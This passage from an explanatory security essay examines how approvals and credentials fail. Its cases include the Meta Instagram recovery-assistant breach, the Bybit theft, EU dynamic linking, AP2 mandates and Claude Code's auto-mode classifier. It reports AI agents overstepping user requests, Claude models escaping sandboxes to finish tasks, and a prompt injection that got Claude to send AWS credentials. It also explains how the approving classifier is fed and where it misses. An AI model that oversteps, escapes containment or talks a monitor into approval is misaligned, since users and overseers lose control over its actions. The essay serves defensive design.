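Fetching the documents also exposes the authorisation server to server-side request forgery, because an unknown client supplies the web address. AWS suspected this type of attack in the Capital One theft. MCP's guidance recommends blocking requests to internal addresses or sending requests through a proxy that blocks them.

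The July version also changed how servers keep track of work that takes several steps. MCP used to provide sessions for this. Servers now create a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later tool calls. The release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents the model's ability to see these handles and pass them between tools as an advantage. But a visible handle can leak, so a server must not treat having one as proof of identity. The guidance recommends storing each handle with the user it belongs to and taking the user's identity from the verified token, so that, in Hardy's terms, the handle designates the basket without granting access to it.

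### How many servers comply

Nobody seems to have measured how many proxies ask for consent to each client. The closest evidence is a study Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, before the current version of the protocol. They found 7,973 working MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% relied on fixed keys, and 30% used OAuth. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 offered dynamic registration.

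They then tested 119 of those 1,118 servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one. Two of their results bear directly on the required repairs:

- 72 servers, or 61%, didn't show the user the return address when asking for consent.
- 28 servers, or 24%, didn't insist that the return address match the registered one. In 13 of these cases the mismatch they allowed was fairly minor.

Zhou and colleagues found that 114 servers let an anonymous client register any return address. This is risky, but it doesn't break the rule on exact matching, which only compares the address in a request with the one the client registered. They want the protocol to require limits on registration as well. They also found that 81 of the 119 servers connected to an outside service through a second OAuth exchange. Those are the servers where reused consent could matter, although the study didn't test whether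 each kept its clients' approvals separate.

The 119 servers don't represent MCP as a whole, because better-protected servers were less likely to be tested. All 119 offered dynamic registration, which the researchers needed to automate their tests, and they had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls.

In a later study, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that about 380 (92%) had no OAuth. Zhou and colleagues found 70%, including servers with fixed keys. The two studies located their servers in different ways, so the difference doesn't show that OAuth use declined. The population of servers also changes quickly, as 42% of those in one of Padilla's scans had disappeared three days later.

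Obsidian Security found that only 3 of the 78 MCP authorisation servers it tested supported metadata documents, but it ran the tests before the July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated the alternative.

Hosting companies may be able to improve these numbers faster than individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted on the MCP platform Smithery accepted connections without a login, because Smithery's gateway requires one for all of them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, though that is only seven servers, so the comparison is rough. It fits the pattern at AWS, where protection spread fastest when the provider turned it on for everyone.

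## Meta's account recovery assistant

An MCP proxy can ask Maria whether she approves a new client because she has already logged in. An account recovery service can't rely on a login, so it takes requests from people it can't yet identify, and it must be able to give them access if they turn out to own the account. In spring 2026, Meta's AI-assisted recovery tool for Instagram let strangers into thousands of accounts.

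### Why Meta gave the job to an assistant

Meta had been under pressure over stolen accounts for years. In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general told the company to spend more on preventing takeovers and to respond to the victims, who were complaining to the states instead. They wrote that they "refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company" (quoted in *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better*, 2024).

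Meta began using AI for much of this work. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. Meta didn't give the rate itself, so the rise could have been from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%.

In March 2026, Meta released its AI support assistant widely on Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta (2026), the assistant can answer questions and take actions for users, such as resetting passwords. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with "select cases in the US and Canada".

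A logged-in user can change only their own password, but a recovery tool must be able to start a reset for any account it serves, usually for someone who has not yet proved that they own it. Human support staff often have the same power.

### The account and the address

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, calls the Instagram tool High Touch Support. Users who were locked out of their accounts could ask it to email them a password reset link, which lets whoever opens it choose a new password. The system should have sent links only to addresses already associated with the account, but it also sent them to other addresses that requesters supplied.

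Resetting a password by email normally works without the company checking who is asking. A stranger can enter somebody else's username, but the reset link goes to the owner's mailbox, which the stranger can't read. This is safe only if the email address comes from the company's records. If the requester can supply a new address, receiving the email doesn't show that they own the account.

The requester therefore designated both the account and the destination. Meta's records showed which addresses belonged to which accounts, but nothing compared the requester's two choices with those records. The comparison would have changed the result in two of these four cases:

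| Who asks | Address they give | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | One on file | The owner gets the link | The owner gets the link |
| A stranger | The owner's, on file | The owner gets an unwanted email | The owner gets an unwanted email |
| A stranger | The stranger's own | The system refuses | The stranger gets the link |
| An owner who has lost the old mailbox | A new one | The system refuses | The owner gets the link |

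The last two requests look the same because each names an account and an unfamiliar address. This is Tyler Close's problem again. Comparing addresses doesn't solve it, because the system then refuses both requests and the genuine owner needs another way to prove who they are. Meta had such methods available, since by December 2025 it was recognising people's usual devices and accepting optional selfie videos as proof of identity.

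Press reports of the fault differ slightly from Meta's account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video posted by hackers appeared to show the assistant linking a new email address to an account and then sending a one-time code there. Meta's letter doesn't mention linking and describes the address as "unassociated". The difference affects the repair, because if an assistant can add an address at a stranger's request, a later check will find that address on file and accept it. The check has to use the addresses that were on file before the request.

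### Six weeks before discovery

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. That day, word of the method was spreading through channels on the messaging service Telegram. That weekend, intruders posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Obama White House's dormant account and on that of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. This publicity probably alerted Meta, although the company hasn't said how it discovered the breach. Other intruders had a financial motive, because short usernames can be resold. The hackers claimed to have taken some worth more than half a million dollars in total.

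*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that the intruders changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders saw. They could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

### How many people, and where

Meta told Maine that the breach had affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 affected people there and said it counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who didn't have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably accessed.

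The letter calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of those people may have recovered their own accounts. Genuine customers also used the tool during those six weeks, and Meta evidently couldn't always tell them from intruders afterwards. SecurityWeek applies the same explanation to the 20,225 total in the Maine filing, which is reasonable if Meta counted people the same way everywhere.

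The larger figure of 34,000 comes from the internal documents, which count about 20,000 of those accounts as breached. The other 14,000, which Isaac and Tan don't explain, probably include accounts where somebody reset the password but nobody managed to get in.

The figure of 20,225 people is probably worldwide, though none of the filings specifies whether they were all in the United States. The field on Maine's form is "total number of persons affected (including residents)", which isn't limited to one country. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the victims, so the same rate across the country would give about 6,700. That estimate is rough, because both states are small and owners of valuable usernames may be more common in other states. But the total also matches the number of breached accounts in Meta's internal documents, and Isaac and Tan don't limit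 that number to one country either.

Meta's March announcement is slight evidence against this, since help for locked-out users began in the United States and Canada. However, the company planned to expand it soon, and the tool's availability in a region doesn't necessarily determine which accounts a stranger can name.

### What two-factor authentication protected

Two-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta's letter, an intruder who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video also said their method failed on every account with a second factor.

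Android Authority reports one exception, in which Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, lost a second account after the company had announced a fix, even though she had two-factor authentication. Meta's filings don't address her case, and whoever took the account may have used another method.

Two-factor authentication helped because the login system checked the code separately. The recovery tool could start a password reset, but logging in still required the code. A tool that could also turn off two-factor authentication would have removed this protection. Companies have a reason to build one, since people lose their phones as well as their passwords.

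### Did anyone have to persuade the assistant?

Many reports, including this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, said that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and can be persuaded or deceived in the same way. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* said the incident showed the "extreme risk" of giving critical support work to a chatbot.

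In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path" for the missing address check. In Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a company spokesperson said that internal checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

The evidence mostly supports Meta on the immediate cause. Someone deceiving a support worker usually needs a story to justify an exception, but these hackers said they had just asked. According to the letter, the system sent the link when it should have rejected the request, and an ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent it too. Goldin may well be right about chatbots in general, but this incident is weak evidence for his view.

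Still, "functioned as intended" is a generous description of a tool that accepts a destination address from a stranger. That design is safe only if another part of the system checks the address, and Meta deployed the tool without making sure the check worked. It is also unclear from the letter whether the model was supposed to notice an unfamiliar address, or whether people could reach the faulty code without using the assistant. If they could reach it only through the assistant, adding the assistant exposed the accounts even though the model did what Meta had designed it to do.

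On both Meta's and Goldin's accounts, the address check belongs outside the model. If Meta is right, the code that issued the links was at fault, so making the model more suspicious would have been the wrong fix. On Goldin's account, a model that strangers can persuade shouldn't make the decision at all. Comparing an address with a list takes no judgement, so ordinary code can do it, and the result is the same however politely or urgently somebody asks. Some agent systems apply such fixed checks to every tool call.

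Goldin's warning matters more for owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, because something then has to judge whether other evidence is good enough. A model could explain the process and collect a selfie video, while a separate system compares the video with the account's earlier records. The model wouldn't need the power to overrule that system. The system could still make mistakes, but a requester couldn't talk it into accepting a poor match.

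### What Meta changed

Meta says that on 31 May it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from its live systems and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also required users of the affected accounts to pass a security check before logging back in, and told them to choose new passwords.

On 1 June a Meta spokesperson said the company had already fixed the issue. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost their accounts the next day, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some users said, publicly or to Android Authority's reporters, that Meta had closed only the visible part of the tool. Their claim conflicts with Meta's letter, and the public record doesn't show which is correct. Intruders may have entered some of the later victims' accounts before the shutdown.

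In the letter of 5 June, Meta promised not to relaunch the tool until the system compared the address with "existing account information" before starting any password reset. It also said it was reviewing similar recovery processes across its platforms. A week later, in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), Meta told users that it had fixed the bug and that intruders might have reached Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram ones.

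The shutdown was narrower than the letter suggests. According to the internal documents, Meta's staff agreed to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. Every other way of reaching the assistant stayed open.

Meta doesn't appear to have announced a relaunch of the tool or published the results of its review. As of late November 2026, Meta's product page still advertises an assistant that can reset passwords, change contact information and help people regain access to their accounts. The page lists these features as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram". It doesn't mention the incident or explain how the assistant now checks users' identities.

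## Approvals that cover something other than what was shown

Meta's recovery tool sent reset links without asking the account owners, whereas the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required at least three people to approve any transfer from its main store of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. In February 2025, the approvers thought they were moving money to another Bybit wallet, but the transaction they approved let thieves take about $1.5 billion.

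### The Bybit theft

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft, on about 21 February, to North Korean hackers, but doesn't explain how they did it. Bybit (2025) announced that day that its staff had been making a scheduled transfer from a cold wallet, which stays offline, to a hot wallet, which has an internet connection. The thieves took more than 400,000 ether, counting a related token. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, held the ether. In a post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), the company said the signing page had shown the right address while the attackers changed how the contract worked.

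Bybit used Safe{Wallet}, whose contract carries out a transaction only when enough authorised people have signed it. Each signature depends on the signer's private key and the exact transaction data, so a signature for one transaction isn't valid for another. Signers review a proposed transaction on Safe's website, then sign it, often with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds their key.

A week after the theft, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) published the Safe team's preliminary findings. The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and used that access to propose a disguised transaction. Outside researchers found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or its website's source code. Bybit (2025) reported that its investigators had found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Both companies had reasons to play down their part, but they agree on where the attackers got in.

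The contract worked as designed. It received enough valid signatures for the exact operation it carried out. The thieves had no authority over the wallet, so they used the signers' authority. Nothing ensured that the description on the website matched the data the signers' devices signed.

### Why more signers did not help

Companies ask for several signatures because they expect different people to make different mistakes. Suppose each signer has a one in ten chance of missing a bad transaction. If those chances are independent, all three signers miss it only once in a thousand times:

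0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Multiplying the signers' individual chances of a miss gives the wrong answer if they all rely on the same information. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that Bybit's signers all used the same compromised website. A false page that convinces one signer will probably convince the others, so the chance that they all miss it stays close to one in ten, and adding a fourth signer would hardly change it.

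Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last. According to his account in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the website showed every signer the correct address and transaction data, and its URL was Safe's. Checking the URL was sensible, but it only confirmed that the page came from Safe.

The hardware wallet's screen was the one display the signers had that didn't depend on the website. CertiK reports that Zhou said he hadn't checked the transaction there before signing. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, also says the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

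The transaction was harder for the signers to check than it sounds. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that some hardware wallets can't display this kind of transaction in detail, so their owners have to "blind-sign" it. Other devices list the fields, but much of the content is raw data that people can't read. The false transaction also resembled a genuine one that Bybit had approved in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that security plans should assume people will sign blind.

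Safe has since added a check that rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match its data. That closes one gap between what a signer signed and what the next signer sees, although somebody who controls the website could still falsify the page. Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that compares every transaction with preset rules. This would be more useful than adding another signer because the service wouldn't depend on the page. But the wallet would have to refuse transactions that hadn't passed through the service, and Bybit's wallet accepted them from anyone who had enough signatures.

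### Dynamic linking

European law has a rule for online payments, called dynamic linking, that addresses this problem in both the signature and the screen. It appears in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The regulation applies to banks and other payment companies, so it did not govern Bybit's wallet.

Payment companies must normally check a payer's identity with two independent elements, such as a PIN and a phone. This check can show that the payer is present without showing what they want to pay, so Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* adds four requirements. The payer must know the amount and the payee. The authentication code produced by the approval must be specific to both. The payment company may accept the code only if it matches the amount and payee that the payer agreed to,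 and any change to either must invalidate the code.

Suppose Maria approves a payment of 100 euros to A, and something changes the payment before it reaches her bank:

| Payment that reaches the bank | Does Maria's code work? |
|---|---|
| 100 euros to A | Yes |
| 1,000 euros to A | No, the amount has changed |
| 90 euros to A | No, a smaller amount is also a change |
| 100 euros to B | No, the payee has changed |

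One way to build this is for Maria's phone to compute the code from the payment itself:

code = *F*(*k*, amount, payee, *n*)

Here *k* is a secret key that the phone shares with the bank, *n* is a number that differs for every payment, and *F* is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The bank puts the payment it is about to make into the same function and compares the two codes. If the payee is now B, the codes differ. The regulation doesn't prescribe this design. Its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures, among other methods, to avoid favouring one technology.

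A one-time password not linked to the payment would work in all four rows of the table. Someone who intercepted it could use it for a different payment, just as Hardy's customer could use the compiler's licence on a different file. With dynamic linking, an interceptor could at most complete the payment Maria wanted.

Bybit's signatures would have passed this part of the test, because each was valid for only one transaction. But a code that matches a payment doesn't protect a payer who saw a different payment on the screen. Article 5 also requires payment companies to protect the information displayed to the payer while the code is generated, sent and used, and Bybit's signers lacked that protection.

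The rule is looser for batches. If Maria approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total and the list of payees, but not to each payee's share. A batch paying 100 euros to A and 200 to B could in principle have the same code as one paying 200 to A and 100 to B. The separate duty to protect the amounts and payees from alteration has to prevent such a swap.

### How often people approve what a coding agent asks

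Coding agents raise the same problem many times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code traditionally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. By saying yes, the user let the agent use the user's authority for that action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the commands they are asked to approve, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users aren't paying attention, because most of the commands are harmless and should be approved. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, but often to ask for a different plan, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the other two.

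Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic approver. The company published five of the figures in this table, and the other four follow by subtraction:

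| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second approver adds little if that approver rarely rejects a command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

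The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what people usually mean by approval fatigue, but it explains only part of the problem, since the testers did very poorly even at the start.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but the difference is in the same direction.

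Users can also give permission in advance. By June 2026, about half of those active on the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any program written in a particular language, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A user who adds such a rule to get past one prompt also approves an unlimited number of later actions without seeing them.

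### What an automatic approver is allowed to read

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, now makes most of the decisions users used to make. Routine operations such as reading files skip the classifier. When a user switches auto mode on, Claude Code sets aside rules that would let the agent run almost anything, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

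The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had already agreed. It withholds the results because prompt injection usually comes from web pages and files. A separate program scans the results for suspicious instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

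This is a sensible way to reduce the agent's influence over its approver, and it avoids some of the problems with privileged monitors that read whatever a stranger submits. But the classifier can't always tell where the details of a tool call came from. If a call names a job to cancel that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection.

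It also tested giving the classifier other inputs. When the classifier received the agent's explanations and the tool results, it caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without information about what the user wanted, an approver can't distinguish an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one.

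The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one blocked. Anthropic's published error rates show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
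| Real cases where the agent overstepped | 52 | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The company has since strengthened the classifier, and in a later test with artificial attacks the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were meant to fool the classifier, so those rates don't predict how often it will fail in ordinary use.

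In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. The company has tried rewording the instructions but hasn't found a change that does more good than harm.

That difficulty starts with how people give instructions. In one case that auto mode is designed to block, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name. The user approved a cancellation, but the agent chose which job to cancel, and that job might belong to somebody else. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

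An agent's instruction can also be mistaken for the user's consent when the agent delegates work. The instruction it gives to a second agent, called a subagent, takes the place of the user's message, so inside the subagent every task looks as if the user had asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while the record still shows that an agent wrote it. It checks the subagent's actions again when the work comes back.

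Prompts and classifiers also depend on limits in the tools themselves. AWS's *Kiro IDE Insufficient File Write Restrictions to Execution-Sensitive Paths* (2026) reports that Kiro, an AI coding program, did not restrict its file-writing tool enough (CVE-2026-10591) and that version 0.11 fixed the problem.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

Dynamic linking can extend from payments to any action an agent proposes. The approval then covers an operation and all its values instead of an amount and a payee.

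Suppose an agent asks to publish a new version of a company's program on its download page. A manager approves, but before publication the agent makes one more change to the program. If the approval covers "publish the new version", the manager has approved a program that didn't exist at the time. The approval system can prevent this with a fingerprint, a short value that a hash function computes from a piece of data. Changing the data in any way changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically find other data with the same one:

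fingerprint = *H*(operation, target, values, requester, expiry time, serial number)

The values have to include the contents of the program, not just its file name. A name can lead to different contents later, as it did when antivirus products deleted the wrong files. The approval then works like this:

1. Ordinary code, not the agent's model, puts the proposed operation and its values in one record.
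2. The approval system computes the fingerprint from that record and produces the manager's display from the same record.
3. The manager approves, and the system signs the fingerprint.
4. The program that will publish the new version computes the fingerprint again from what it is about to publish. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anybody has already used the serial number.
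5. If everything matches, it marks the serial number as used and carries out exactly what is in the record.

Each part deals with a different failure. The fingerprint catches changes, including those made between the check and the use. The serial number limits the approval to one use. Without it, an agent with permission for one 40-euro refund could make ten identical ones. The approval expires because an action that was harmless on Monday may do damage on Friday. Producing the display from the same record prevents the ordinary version of what happened at Bybit, in which people see one thing and sign another. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the display, so the display has to run somewhere neither the agent nor an outsider can alter.

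A summary written by the agent shouldn't replace the display. Even if the summary were accurate nearly every time, the manager would be approving the agent's description while the system executed the record.

A program can write the same data in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order, and each version has a different fingerprint. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a standard for shopping through agents, therefore requires programs to put the data in one standard form before signing it.

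### Signed mandates for shopping agents

This idea is most developed in payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an agent can prove to a shop and a payment company that a user authorised a purchase. The proof is a mandate, a signed record that the agent can carry but can't alter without detection. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even at companies that use language models to communicate.

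When the user is present for a purchase, the shop signs the final checkout, with its items and prices, and sends it to the agent. The agent prepares one mandate for the checkout and another for the payment, both containing the checkout's fingerprint, and passes them to a "trusted surface", a display that must not use a language model. The user reviews the purchase there and signs. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing a credential for the purchase, and the shop checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it created.

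If Maria approves a basket of ingredients and the agent then adds the frying pan the recipe recommends, the checkout has a new fingerprint and the shop has to refuse the old mandate. The payment company doesn't need to know what she bought, because the fingerprint connects the payment to the basket. The specification also requires the shop's signature to include a random element. Otherwise, somebody with the fingerprint could guess likely baskets and compute their fingerprints until one matched.

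This is dynamic linking extended to cover the list of items being bought. In many cases it isn't necessary, since the specification notes that a user who is there to approve the final checkout could often use an ordinary web checkout instead.

Mandates are more useful when the user is away. AP2 has two kinds: a closed mandate authorises one finalised purchase, and an open mandate records the user's limits before the agent has chosen anything. Maria might sign an open mandate for dinner ingredients costing up to 60 euros. It includes her agent's public key, so another program that copies the mandate can't use it. The agent later signs a closed mandate for a particular basket, and the shop and the payment company check that the basket is within her limits. AP2 recommends making an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

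Here the approval sets limits instead of covering one exact action, and the agent decides anything that Maria doesn't think to restrict. If her mandate restricts only the total, a frying pan passes as long as the basket costs less than 60 euros. If it also restricts the kinds of goods, the shop can refuse the pan.

An open mandate could also pay for several baskets unless something prevents it. Under the specification, the agent must not present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. It is strange to rely on the agent to follow this rule when the same document treats the agent as a potential attacker. Shops and payment companies should keep their own record of mandates already used for a payment, much as the program in the publishing example keeps a list of serial numbers.

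It is also unclear how open mandates fit European law. When Maria signs one, there is no final amount and perhaps no payee, so no code can be specific to them. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that current UK and EU rules don't explicitly address authentication that a person didn't initiate. The law firm suggests giving agents limited, short-lived tokens to prove that the user has already authenticated, but thinks companies may have to ask regulators whether this is enough.

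The EU's replacement law may not settle it soon. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) issued in April keeps dynamic linking for remote payments and lets a payer authenticate once for a series of recurring transfers whose amounts can vary, if an agreement with the payee sets out when and how. This resembles an open mandate, but it requires a known payee, which an agent comparing shops doesn't yet have. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none and that Parliament had yet to vote. The European Banking Authority has a year from the law's entry into force to draft the detailed standards, so firms probably won't have them before 2028.

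### When the description is true and the approval is still wrong

A bound approval guarantees that the system does what the approver was shown, but not that the approver read it. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command even though the prompt showed it in full. Adding a fingerprint, a serial number and an expiry time to every prompt would not have changed the result.

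Binding also doesn't help someone who reads the description and misjudges it. Banks see this in authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades somebody to send money. The amount is right, the payee is the one the victim entered, and the code is valid for both. The UK has moved most of the loss to payment companies. According to Freshfields, the sender's company must usually reimburse the customer, up to £85,000, and then split the cost equally with the recipient's company. Freshfields thinks regulators might treat fraud through agents similarly. That would give payment companies a reason to look for fraudulent payments that their customers have properly approved.

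Signed mandates have the same weakness when used as evidence in a dispute. They can show which checkout the user signed and which limits the user set, but not whether the user understood either. A company with a valid signature on file may be less inclined to ask whether the user did.

Making approvals exact also makes it harder to get people to read them. Approving each action separately is safest in theory, but an agent that takes hundreds of actions then needs hundreds of approvals. A broad approval needs attention only once, and people seem to give plans more thought than individual commands, but it covers actions nobody has seen. Open mandates are a reasonable compromise for shopping, where a price limit is easy to understand and caps the damage. An equivalent limit for work on a company's servers is much harder to write. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes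 changes there themselves, although its own experiment gives little reason to expect much from a review that consists of clicking through prompts.

It is better not to rely on anyone's approval for the worst actions. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to allow certain actions, called "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Rivas and colleagues make a similar suggestion about Bybit's wallet, which could do far more than the company needed. If the wallet had used a simpler contract that could only transfer money, the signers could not have handed over control of it by mistake. The thieves could still have tried to redirect a transfer, but the hardware wallet could then have shown the amount and recipient in readable form.

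## Secret managers and credential brokers for agents

Auto mode's classifier can miss an attempt to send secrets outside the company. An agent can't leak secrets it doesn't have, so many companies try to keep passwords and access keys out of their agents' reach. But the agents still need to get into databases and code repositories, so another program has to hold the keys and either lend them to the agents or use them on the agents' behalf.

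Hartman gives the example of an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong, and messages the staff on call. The company can give the agent credentials for all four services at the start, or have it fetch each one from a secret manager as needed. The company can also put a credential broker between the agent and the services, which adds the right credential to each request after it leaves the agent's environment.

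| Arrangement | Can a steered agent copy the credentials? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds all four | Yes, all at once | Anything they permit, until they expire or somebody withdraws them |
| The agent fetches each one when needed | Yes, each one it fetches | Anything that credential permits until it expires, and then request another |
| A broker adds them to requests | No | Anything the broker will forward, for as long as the session lasts |

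An agent that oversteps on its own has the same options as one steered by an outsider. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less prone to escape in controlled tests. However, a secret manager may still need to guard against the agent itself.

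### When the agent holds the key

Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which runs agents for other companies, originally kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection could therefore expose the tokens just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anyone who obtained them could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

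Anthropic reports that, in a February 2026 exercise, one of its researchers persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a success rate for such tricks in general. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach, would have worked.

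### The AgentCore finding

In September 2026, researchers described credentials that could be reached from a sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for building and running agents. The sandbox is part of AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which agents use to run code. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust found a flaw in the function that adds software packages to the sandbox. The function checked package names but accepted some that made the sandbox run commands.

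If the customer had attached a role to the sandbox, those commands could obtain the role's temporary credentials, much as the Capital One intruder got credentials from the metadata service. The person who supplied the package name could then use the customer's permissions outside the sandbox.

AWS fixed the function twice. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden input, which AWS corrected in version 1.6.1. Garcia then bypassed the new check, and in July AWS released version 1.18.1, which treats a package name purely as text. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), its bulletin on the second flaw, AWS thanks Garcia and BeyondTrust and tells customers who can't upgrade not to give the function untrusted or "model-generated" input. That would rule out much of the function's intended use, because in an agent the model usually chooses the packages. Customers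 who must accept such names can check them against strict naming rules first.

The July bulletin describes commands running inside the sandbox and doesn't mention credentials. Customers could have judged their own risk better if it had told them to look at the attached role, although AWS could argue that the damage depends on that role, which the customer chooses. The fix doesn't remove the credentials from the sandbox. Other code there can presumably still use an attached role, since that is why customers attach one, so the role should have as few permissions as possible.

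### Fetching a key when it is needed

A secret manager reduces the number of credentials an agent has at any moment. Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* describes the login company's secret manager, Token Vault, which supplies a credential for one task when the agent is about to act. The credential expires immediately afterwards.

Hartman has proposed a more elaborate design to the IETF. He calls it a credential broker, but it gives the agent a temporary token, so in the terms used here it is closer to a secret manager. The agent proves its identity and describes what it needs. One part of the system compares this request with the company's rules and the agent's usual behaviour, but has no access to credentials. A second part creates credentials only when it receives a signed approval from the first. The system automatically approves low-risk requests, such as reading performance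 figures, and the token for these lasts 60 seconds.

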